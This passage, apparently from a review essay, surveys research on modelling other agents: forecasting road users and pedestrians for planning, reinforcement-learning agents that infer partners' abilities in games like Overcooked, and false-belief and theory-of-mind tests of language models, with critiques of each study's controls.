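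MTR-Mini has 86 per cent fewer parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) than MTR. It matched MTR with the single-path planner and beat it with the contingency planner, though that lead depends on very few scenes. MTR-Mini caused one collision to MTR's four with the contingency planner, and eight to MTR's six with the single-path planner. The results support the claim that the smaller networks drive about as well as the large ones, but they are weak evidence that the smaller networks drive better.

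Bouzidi and colleagues argue that stability matters as well as accuracy. The third column of the table gives the change in a forecast from one time step to the next, relative to the road user's speed. Autobot's forecasts shifted about twice as much as those of the other full-sized networks. With the single-path planner, Autobot scored well below the crude rule, which was far less accurate but much steadier. If two paths are almost equally probable, the more probable one can change every tenth of a second, and a planner that receives only that path keeps revising its course. The contingency planner plans for both paths, so the change affects it less.

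Tran and colleagues, however, found only a weak link between the stability of forecasts and driving quality, possibly because they used different planners. Autobot also tended to give a low probability to the path the road user actually took, so instability may not be the only cause of its poor scores.

Open-loop scores can still be useful. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at the self-driving company Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving. As they increased the computing power used for training, prediction error fell and closed-loop driving improved. The models forecast other road users and plan the car's own path together, so the experiment cannot show which ability was responsible. The result also may not apply to comparisons between different designs, because these models all share one. Scaling up a single design may reduce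 errors of every kind, but two designs with the same average error can fail in different situations.

Some newer open-loop scores for complete driving systems also take account of collisions and progress along the route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and closed-loop driving across eight systems, though some systems ranked differently on the two measures. However, *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of road events in which gains in open-loop score did not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving. The best of 20 learned systems succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for a rule-based planner.

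### Robots among people

In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) sent a robot across a 3.6-by-4.5-metre room while people walked through it. When three people were walking normally, a neural network that produced 20 forecasts at a time had an average error of 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 metres for a method that assumed constant velocity. The robot was neither significantly safer nor significantly faster with the network. With only 10 to 20 trials per predictor in each condition, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. They point out that the network forecasts the robot's path along with everyone else's. Whenever the planner chose a path other than the one forecast, the forecasts for the people were probably no longer valid.

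*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 80 people. Pairs of participants built block towers in a 3.5-metre-square space while a robot drove between their tables. Lower prediction error (ADE) went with slightly lower productivity for the people and for the team as a whole. The dynamics gap does not explain this, because the researchers measured ADE during these encounters. The robot reached its goals fastest when it ignored people, but participants found this more uncomfortable than when it used a neural predictor. Whether better predictions help therefore depends partly on whether the goal is speed or comfort.

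ADE also scores errors of the same size equally, even when their consequences differ. In an example from Stratton and colleagues, a robot underestimates someone's walking speed, calculates that it has time to cross in front of them, and blocks their way. An equally large error about someone walking away from the robot might make no difference.

One predictor assumed that people and the robot would cooperate equally to avoid each other. Its error was 0.95 metres at the French site, close to the best, but 1.51 metres at the American site, the worst of the four predictors. On average, people at the American site did not make way for the robot at all. The robot there weighed 24.5 kilograms, compared with 226 kilograms at the French site. The researchers suspect that the smaller robot was easier to ignore, but the sites differed in other ways too.

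### Scoring the errors that affect decisions

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose judging predictors by different standards in different scenes. On a quiet motorway, they argue, a predictor should be accurate, but at a busy junction it should cover the various ways in which others might move. A neural network estimates the probability P that a scene is critical, and the predictor's score is

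P × diversity − (1 − P) × ADE,

where diversity is a measure of how widely the forecast paths spread out. In tests on 9,059 scenes, this score had a correlation of 0.18 to 0.27 with driving quality, depending on the predictor. For low ADE, the correlation was −0.34 to −0.40, which means that the car tended to drive better when the forecasts were worse. One possible reason is that errors in metres are larger in fast traffic, and fast travel counts towards driving quality.

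The new score is an improvement, but its correlation with driving quality is only 0.27, so it accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. In critical scenes, a predictor can also improve its score by spreading out its forecasts, whether or not the extra paths are plausible.

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, judge predictions by the decisions they lead to. After a drive, they use what everyone did to work out the robot's best action in hindsight, and compare it with the action the robot took. A large difference, or high regret, suggests that a wrong prediction led to a bad decision. In one scene, the robot keeps expecting a distant vehicle to change lanes, which produces a high ADE but little regret. In another, it expects a stopped truck to pull away, and hits it. The 20 worst scenes by ADE and the 20 worst by regret overlapped by only 35 per cent.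 The calculation assumes that other people would have done the same if the robot had acted differently, so it ignores some of the interaction that causes the dynamics gap.

A more direct test is to correct a system's predictions and see whether its decisions improve. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a language model played a game against an opponent. When the researchers replaced the model's estimates of the opponent's beliefs with correct ones, it chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36.

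Nakamura and colleagues retrained a driving predictor on scenes from the car's own simulated drives. Training on the 20 scenes with the highest regret reduced the collision penalty in other high-regret scenes by 65 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for 20 random scenes and 89 per cent for all 76 available scenes. The test included only three high-regret scenes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Across the differently trained predictors, lower prediction error went with better driving in the high-regret scenes, where accuracy affected the car's decisions, but not in the others.

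## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning model the agents around them?

Most agents trained by reinforcement learning have at best an implicit model of other agents, so researchers cannot swap it for another model or score its accuracy directly. A network trained only to predict other agents' behavior is easier to study. An early example is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018).

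### A network that only watches

ToMnet uses three neural networks to predict how simulated agents will behave in small mazes. The character net turns recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, which should capture lasting traits such as the agent's favourite object. The mental state net turns the current episode so far into a second list. The prediction net combines both lists with the current state of the maze to predict the agent's next move, the object the agent will consume and the cells it will visit.

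In the main experiments, the watched agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to visit a subgoal and then consume a preferred object. Some were blind, some saw the cells around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. After observing a new agent for a few episodes, ToMnet made predictions that suited the agent's type. For example, it predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall, and that agents with sight and memory would explore the maze and seek out the subgoal. It also split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following the wall on the left and one that followed the wall on the right.

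ToMnet had not trained on the 120 test agents, but they came from the same three types as the training agents and had learned the same task. Such similarity improved accuracy in a simpler experiment with agents that moved randomly. Some of these agents nearly always made the same move, while others varied their moves a lot. ToMnet predicted new agents better when they were of the kind it had trained on. When it had trained on both kinds, its predictions allowed for either.

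ToMnet's false-belief test is the grid-world test described in the first section. The objects in the maze occasionally traded places just as the agent reached the subgoal. If its preferred object had been within two cells, the agent saw the swap and became much less likely to return to the old spot, so these trials act as a true-belief control. If the object had been further away, the agent did not see the swap and still went back. ToMnet correctly predicted both patterns, even though its input showed the whole maze, including every swap.

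ToMnet did not learn a sharp limit to the agents' vision, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them. Its predictions followed the same pattern even when its training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an understanding of false beliefs can arise simply from observing competent agents that see only part of their world. But a network could also make correct predictions by learning that distant changes seldom affect an agent's next move, without representing what the agent believes. In a further experiment, the agents had different fields of view, and ToMnet used each agent's past behaviour to infer roughly how far it could see and adjusted its predictions accordingly. This counts against the simplest version of the alternative explanation, in which the network learns one cut-off distance for all agents, but a separate cut-off for each agent could still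 produce the result.

The researchers also trained ToMnet to state where an agent believed the objects to be. To provide correct answers for training, they built the watched agents to report their own beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this method will scale, since real agents rarely supply such reports. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. To learn this way by that age, a baby would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

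### Food that a rival can see

ToMnet could observe the whole environment, learned from correct answers and did not have to act. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) studied agents without these three advantages. They based the task on experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when the dominant one could not see one of the pieces.

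In the simulated version, only the subordinate learns. It earns 1,000 points for eating food the dominant cannot see and loses 1,000 for eating food the dominant can see. The dominant sees everything in front of it and nothing behind. To choose correctly, the subordinate has to combine the dominant's position and orientation with the food's position. The food and the dominant start in random places, which gives more than 20,000 possible arrangements.

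The best agent ate the food in 93.4 per cent of the trials in which it was safe to do so, and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of the others. This agent saw the world from its own viewpoint and chose between moves such as "forward" and "left". Agents that received a map-like view from above learned the task poorly. But when the researchers trained networks only to answer whether the dominant could see the food, accuracy was close to perfect with the map-like view and about 83 per cent with the agent's own viewpoint. The agents with the map apparently had trouble turning what they saw into the right steps, so their low scores are poor evidence that they could not tell what the dominant saw.

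Labash and colleagues also trained probes on each layer of the agents' networks. In three of the four types of agent, the probes reliably decoded from the activations whether the dominant could see the food.

This is still weak evidence that the agents represented another agent's view. If the dominant agent were replaced with a lamp that spoils any food in its beam, the positions, directions and rewards could all stay the same. The same policy would then be just as successful, even though a lamp sees nothing. The researchers call the result only "level 0" perspective taking, because their agents practised one task for thousands of episodes, whereas children and chimpanzees pass comparable tests without training.

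### Coordination by habit

Agents that learn together can coordinate without modelling each other. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. Each agent developed a favourite landmark, and in one run the third agent covered landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the team's successful episodes.

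The researchers then paired each agent with two scripted partners that always went to the same landmarks, leaving one free. When landmark 3 was free, the third agent and its partners covered all the landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes. When either of the other two was free, they did so in only 5 per cent and 2 per cent of episodes, respectively. An agent that had learned to watch where its teammates were heading should have gone to whichever landmark was free.

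Such habits can also inflate probe scores, since a probe that always outputs "landmark 3" can predict the third agent's destination almost perfectly. Matiisen and colleagues therefore trained another set of agents and shuffled their order in every episode, so that none could rely on a particular teammate's habits. Probes on one agent's activations correctly predicted another's destination 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They were more accurate on the network's first-layer activations than on its raw input, which suggests that the network had made this information more explicit. The shuffled agents were about as successful with the scripted partners as with each other.

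*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses an even simpler game, in which two players must independently pick the same card out of five. Players that train together can win by always choosing the red card, or the one on the left. To prevent this, the experimenters rearrange the cards differently for each player. Before picking, the players can point at cards for a while, and they must use each other's pointing to agree on one.

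### Partners with different strengths

Researchers often test cooperation with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a reward for each soup they deliver. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used it to test whether an agent would learn to model its partner without a component or reward designed for that purpose. Their agent was a recurrent network, whose memory is a set of numbers that it updates at every step.

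The partners differed in how long they paused between actions, both when preparing ingredients and when serving soup. The agent could not observe these speeds directly, but it could choose which of the two jobs its partner did, so it could benefit from learning what each partner was good at.

The researchers tested the agent in five kitchens with partners it had not met in training. It delivered more soups than an agent without memory or one trained with a single partner, and it was better at giving each partner the job that partner did faster. Probes could not recover a partner's speeds from the agent's memory at the start of an episode, but became more accurate as the episode went on.

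In three of the kitchens, the researchers also replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent gave the new partner the other job for most of the remaining time, and soup production recovered. Its memory came to resemble its memory in episodes spent entirely with the second type of partner. The agent in this test had some practice with such changes, because its partner had also changed in about half of its training episodes.

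Three comparison agents help to explain these results:

- **No memory.** This agent saw the same kitchen but could not accumulate evidence about its partner. Its poor performance rules out the possibility that the current scene alone is enough to act well.
- **One training partner.** This agent had a memory and could assign jobs, but it never needed to tell partners apart. It did worse with new partners, so memory and practice at the game do not suffice without variety.
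- **No influence.** This agent trained with the full range of partners but could not assign jobs. Probes recovered much less about the partners' speeds from its memory, so meeting varied partners is not enough to make an agent keep track of their abilities.

Surprisingly, probes recovered even less from the memory of the agent without influence than from the memory of the agent with one training partner. The agent with one training partner had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, so some of what the probes recovered must be a by-product of having a memory. For example, the memory might reflect how quickly soups had been appearing, or contain the agent's own latest order. If an agent keeps telling its partner to serve, a probe could use that order to identify the partner as a fast server. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the memory to see whether the agent's orders would change,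 which would have tested more directly whether the agent used the information.

The agent's own speed also affected whether it took its partner's abilities into account. When the researchers made the agent faster, it tended to settle on a policy that ignored those abilities. We would expect this from the theorems on general agents, which require an agent to know only what affects its success.

In a last experiment, the agent could perceive only its own position, its direction and what it was holding. Some of its partners prepared ingredients reliably, and others did so almost at random. With new partners, the agent delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. The agent clearly adapted, but perhaps only to how often a soup was ready when it came to collect one.

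### New partners in new kitchens

All these agents trained in the same kitchens where the researchers later tested them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They first trained six partners, each by having it play with itself in many randomly generated kitchens. They also saved earlier, weaker versions of these partners, then trained a new agent with the whole collection.

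This agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. To measure how well the agent anticipated its partner, Zhang and colleagues compared the partner's position in the predicted state with its current position and inferred a predicted move (up, down, left, right or stay). This measure cannot distinguish standing idle from actions that leave the partner in place, such as dropping an onion into a pot.

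The agent's predictions of its partners' moves were well above chance throughout an episode for AI partners, and above chance for human partners. Beating chance is easy here because players often stand still or keep walking in the same direction. A stricter test would compare the agent with a rule that predicts the partner will repeat its last move.

Games with human partners went better when the agent predicted the person's moves more accurately, but this does not show that accurate prediction caused the better results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict, and skilled players would also deliver more soups. The researchers also tested the agent with human proxies, which are networks trained to imitate recorded human play. The agent scored higher with these proxies than rival agents did, but this comparison measured only scores, so it does not show whether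 better prediction went with better coordination.

Removing the prediction task from training clearly reduced the agent's performance with other AI agents. This is better evidence that prediction helps, but the agent had to predict the kitchen as well as its partner, so the benefit could come from either. In games with 73 people in two kitchens that it had never trained in, the full agent outscored all five rivals, and participants rated it the most adaptable.

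Partner variety seems to matter even for agents trained in many environments. In a simpler game, two players had to meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal locations, an agent trained only with itself scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent.

### Reacting to cues or representing the partner

An agent can adapt to its partner without representing the partner. Suppose an agent in a cooking game follows the rule "if the pot is still empty after 50 steps, fetch the onions yourself". It will seem to recognise slow partners and make up for them, but it would do the same with a fast partner if the onions were far away.

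Zhang and colleagues rule out the simplest explanation of this kind, that the agent responds only to the current scene. They collected thousands of games and picked out situations that the agent had often met with poor, average and good partners alike. In one, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a good partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, apparently because it expects the partner to bring the last onion. With a poor partner, it more often walks to the upper pot and completes that soup itself. In all five standard kitchens, the agent's choices in identical situations varied with the partner's skill more than chance would explain.

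The difference must come from the agent's memory, and classifiers could tell from the agent's activations how skilled the partner was. In games with people, the same classifiers tended to rate those with more Overcooked experience as more skilled. But the memory might only record that soups have been slow to appear. An experimenter could test whether the agent models its partner by causing the same delays in another way, such as making a skilled partner wait for ingredients. An agent that models skill should not treat this partner as unskilled, at least if it can see the cause of the delay.

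Mon-Williams and colleagues propose another test, copying an agent's memory from the end of one episode into the start of the next. If the memory contains information about the partner, the agent should adapt faster when it meets the same partner again. Faster adaptation to that partner in a different kitchen, where the old cues no longer apply, would be even stronger evidence.

Another approach is to hide the partner, so the agent has to rely on what it has already observed. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, built an agent for games in which the partner often walks out of view. During training, one part of the agent's network learns to predict where the partner is and another learns to predict what the partner will do, using recordings of what the partner did. The researchers withheld orientation data from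 both parts because the network could have used it as a shortcut. After training, the agent receives only its own observations.

On one benchmark with 12 unfamiliar partners, this agent scored 249 in the most open layout, where the best rival scored 166, and 126 in a ring-shaped layout, where the best rival scored 77. In another layout the scores were 25 and 24, a difference well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues also changed how they generated the training partners, so these scores alone do not show how much the predictions helped. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) likewise gives an Overcooked agent a separate network to predict its partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and trains that network on correct labels from the game. Results from agents like these can show that a partner model is useful, but not that reward alone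 produces one.

### Acting on what others believe

The Overcooked experiments so far concern a partner's skill, position and next moves, all of which an agent could predict without considering that its partner might be mistaken. *ToM2Vec* (2026) adds closed cupboards to the game for a Sally-Anne test. One player rearranges the ingredients, and an "overseer" agent has to recognise that the other player now has a false belief about where the ingredients are. A separate question checks whether the overseer itself knows where they are. Over 50 trials, the overseer scored 0.74 before training and 0.88 after. But the trained overseer only tied with self-consistency, a method that takes the most common of several sampled answers. Like ToMnet, the overseer only watches the players.

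Card games can require players to act on such inferences. In the cooperative game Hanabi, players have different information about the cards. Hanabi has long been the main test of whether independently trained agents can cooperate, but Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* that recent agents achieve near-perfect scores with each other. They propose using another cooperative game, Yōkai, instead. Its players take turns peeking at hidden cards and moving them, so a player's knowledge of where a card is can go out of date. The researchers designed the environment to test whether agents can keep track of such beliefs while they play.

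## What do false-belief tests show about language models?

Psychologists designed false-belief tests for children, but the stories are easy to put in writing, so researchers soon gave them to language models. Like a child, a model can correctly say where a character will look for an object, but for the wrong reason.

### One story in eight versions

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used stories like this one. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then fills in the blank in two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and can see that it is full of ___. The correct word is "popcorn", and this sentence checks that the model has followed the story. In the other, she phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of ___. The correct word is "chocolate",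 and this sentence tests what the model expects Sam to believe. Both words occur equally often in the story, so a model can't get the answers by counting them.

Each story also has three true-belief controls. In one, Sam looks inside the bag. In another, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes him. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate throughout, making eight versions of the story. The table shows how four fixed ways of answering would score on the sentence about Sam's belief.

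| Version | Right answer | Always "chocolate" | Name the label | Name the contents | Assume Sam is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn, labelled "chocolate" | chocolate | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, but Sam looks inside | popcorn | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Popcorn, labelled "popcorn" | popcorn | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Labelled "chocolate", but Sam's cousin tells her | popcorn | fail | fail | pass | fail |
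| Chocolate, labelled "popcorn" | popcorn | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, but Sam looks inside | chocolate | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Chocolate, labelled "chocolate" | chocolate | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Labelled "popcorn", but Sam's cousin tells her | chocolate | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Three of the four habits give correct answers for the original story, but none does so for more than six of the eight versions. A model solves the task only if it completes both sentences correctly in all eight versions. Someone who chose each of the 16 completions by tossing a coin would succeed on average once in 65,536 attempts.

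A model could pass all eight versions by following a more elaborate rule, giving the label as its answer unless Sam opens the bag or someone tells her what is in it. It is hard to say how far following this rule falls short of understanding Sam. The rule would fail if the bag were transparent, and some early models did fail when that change was made.

Controls also cannot rule out that the story was in a model's training text. A research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis therefore wrote new stories in August 2021, and the models Kosinski tested were trained on text collected before September 2021. A new story prevents a model from repeating a stored answer, but not from recognising a familiar plot with different names and details. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to Kosinski, calls for tasks whose whole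 pattern differs from those in the published literature.

### The first results

Models' scores on Kosinski's test changed a great deal as he improved it. In the first version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI's model davinci-002 solved 70 per cent of 40 tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. After criticism from other researchers, Kosinski revised the stories and added the true-belief controls. On the revised test, the next model in the series, davinci-003, solved only 20 per cent, as did ChatGPT-3.5-turbo. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75 per cent, and the smaller and older models solved none. The journal PNAS published the revised study in 2024.

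Kosinski again compared the best model's score with that of six-year-olds, but the children's scores came from earlier studies that used different false-belief tests. He suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language.

A model can also be uncertain when its answer is correct. Kosinski sampled 1,000 continuations from ChatGPT-4 of the version in which Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label. Sam reported popcorn in 88.5 per cent of them and chocolate in 11.5 per cent. The misleading label still influenced some continuations, although Sam had seen the popcorn.

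Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B a wider set of tests and compared their scores with people's. They ran each test in 15 separate chats per model. People and all three models scored close to 100 per cent on stories like Sally-Anne, including newly written ones.

Their true-belief control was weaker than Kosinski's. In it, the other character moves a different object from the one the absent character hid. A model that always names the last location in the story would fail this control. But a model that always names the place where the absent character left the object would get a perfect score, because that is the right answer in both the control and the false-belief version.

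The same study shows how much a missing control can affect results. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The model must say whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. LLaMA2-70B did better than people on such stories, and GPT-4 did much worse. In nearly all their errors, the GPT models answered that the story did not contain enough information to be sure. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

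But in all these stories the right answer is that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always assumes ignorance would get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three variants, where the remark suggests that the speaker didn't know, that she did, or neither. GPT-4's answers differed between all three variants, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers when the remark suggested knowledge as when it suggested neither, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its lead over people was probably due to a tendency to assume ignorance.

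Other researchers tested more deeply nested beliefs, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) compared five models with adults on handwritten stories of this kind. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and beat them on sixth-order questions, which have six such layers. Adults find those layers hard to track, so the result may reflect GPT-4's ability to parse long sentences as much as any insight into the characters.

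### Can language statistics explain the human results?

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. Companies can, by contrast, change or withdraw closed models at any time, and outsiders seldom know what text those models were trained on.

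In a typical story, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket, either in front of John or while he is away. The passage breaks off at "John thinks the book is in the" or at "John looks for the book in the". The researchers also varied which location the story mentions first and which it mentions last. With 12 stories in 16 versions each, they had 192 passages. For each one they calculated

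log odds = ln( P(box) / P(basket) ),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as the next one. A model that gives "box" a probability of 0.3 and "basket" 0.1 has log odds of about 1.1. The log odds should be positive if John was away and negative if he was watching. A model that always favours the box will be right half the time.

In 14 of the 41 models, John's presence or absence shifted the log odds by more than chance would explain, always in the right direction. A model can show this sensitivity and still give many wrong answers. Average accuracy across all the models was 56.4 per cent, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 per cent. The 613 people who each completed one passage were right 82.7 per cent of the time. People had scored almost perfectly in Strachan and colleagues' test, so "human level" depends heavily on the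 wording and the way people take the test.

Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions made a significant difference. The trend was not consistent, since the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 beat the 32-billion-parameter version.

Trott and colleagues also wanted to know whether people could acquire this ability from language alone, and *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains the reasoning. A language model's probabilities reflect which words tend to follow which in text. If those probabilities fully account for people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce theory of mind. If what John saw still helps predict people's answers after accounting for the probabilities, people must be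 drawing on something else, such as experience outside language or an innate capacity.

For all 41 models, adding what John saw to the model's log odds still considerably improved the prediction of people's answers. The best model's log odds accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation in people's answers across passages. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics, as these models capture them, explain some but not all of people's sensitivity to what others know.

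The qualification "as these models capture them" is needed because the sample contained no closed frontier models, and a better learner might find more in the same text. The best model scored 8 points below people. A tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about the same amount, but the trend is too loose to show whether a larger model would close the gap. However, these models had already been trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, so people must at least learn more efficiently or from other sources.

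Language statistics did account for a subtler effect. Both people and models were more likely to answer "box", the original location, after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", and the size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. We tend to write that someone *thinks* something when we doubt it, so the verb is evidence that John is mistaken. People who write such tests can therefore give away part of the answer in the wording of the question.

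### Broader tests

False-belief stories are only one way to test theory of mind, and the best models now find the standard ones easy. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, collected 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology, and turned them into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1
- **Meta:** Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B
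- **Mistral:** Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B
- **Alibaba:** Qwen 7B, Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-Max
- **Others:** DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi K2

The Llama 2 models, from 2023, answered 45 to 55 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, answered more than 80 per cent correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. Tong and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in different orders, so a preference for option A could not raise the score.

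Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80 and 95 per cent. Scores were about 15 points lower on questions about second-order beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks, than on questions about first-order beliefs. On questions about what another person can see, the median score was only about 20 per cent, which is below chance. This suggests a consistent mistake, perhaps that the models describe the scene from the wrong position. However, 300 of the 500 questions in this category come from just five scenes in which a script swapped the names of the objects, so a model that misreads one scene will fail dozens of questions.

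The order of difficulty also differed from children's. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on stories about hidden emotions, which children find hard until about the age of six. It scored only 62 per cent on the See-Know task, which children pass earlier and which tests whether they can tell if someone has seen enough to know a fact. If GPT-5.1 cannot reliably tell who knows what, its correct answers about false beliefs may depend partly on the familiar form of the stories.

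GPT-5.1 wrote most of the questions from examples and proposed the answers. Two people then answered each question independently, and an expert revised or removed any question on which they disagreed with GPT-5.1. This process probably favoured GPT-5.1, yet it scored only 62 per cent. Tong and colleagues also told the models to answer immediately, without reasoning, so the scores may understate how well the models could do if they reasoned first.

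### Writing out who believes what

A multiple-choice answer reveals little about how a model understands the rest of the story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly infer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) use this example in *OmniToM* to argue that models should write out all the relevant beliefs.

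The test uses 895 short stories and has two stages. First, a model reads a story and lists the facts and what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Then it labels each belief in seven ways, for instance by whether the belief is true, who has access to the information, and whether the character saw it, heard it or inferred it. The reference answers contain 22,343 beliefs.

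The best model correctly labelled 85.95 per cent of beliefs, but scored only 61.63 per cent on F1 when it had to list them. F1 combines the share of listed beliefs that match the reference with the share of reference beliefs that the model lists. If the two shares are equal, a score of about 62 per cent means that the model missed 38 per cent of the reference beliefs and that 38 per cent of the beliefs it listed were not in the reference.

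Performance dropped when models had to turn facts in the story into the beliefs of particular characters. In the labelling stage, they had the most trouble identifying who had access to which information. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is tracking what each character knows, rather than understanding the story. This fits GPT-5.1's poor result on the See-Know task.

The F1 scores are less reliable than this pattern. People annotated only 21 stories in full, and the researchers used these to choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the reference answers for the other 895. GPT-5 judged whether a model's wording matched the reference. There are also many reasonable ways to list the beliefs in a story, so a model may lose points for leaving out a belief that Claude included. A mistake about Bob's view of Alice also doesn't show that the model guessed the answer about the box, because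 that question depends only on Bob's own belief.

### Predicting an opponent

All these tests use stories about characters the model never interacts with. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues instead had models play games against an opponent. They use "mentalization" to mean inferring others' beliefs and intentions in order to guide one's own choices.

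In the inspection game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. Both chose at the same time in each of 150 rounds. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect of it. Some of the models received a prompt to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, prediction prompt | Accuracy of its predictions |
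|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | at chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt, did about as well as the 67 people who played. All other combinations of model and prompt did worse than people. Sohail and colleagues credit the prompt with improving the models' reasoning about the opponent but, as in driving, better performance doesn't prove better predictions. Improved reasoning can hardly explain Gemini's results, because its payoff rose by more than half although its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped just by making the models less repetitive.

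The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. The researchers replaced the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models have biases about the usual words. GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to each opponent and did better than people.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted formal models of reasoning to the players' choices. In the inspection game, the model that best fit people's choices was one in which the player considers how its own moves will influence the opponent. A good fit shows that a player's choices resemble those the model predicts, but another process could produce the same choices.

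### What does a pass show?

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind partly because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether a model attributes the same beliefs to a character as people do, and others ask whether it does so by the same kind of computation. Most of the evidence for a theory of mind concerns the first question and most of the evidence against it concerns the second, so both sides could be right.

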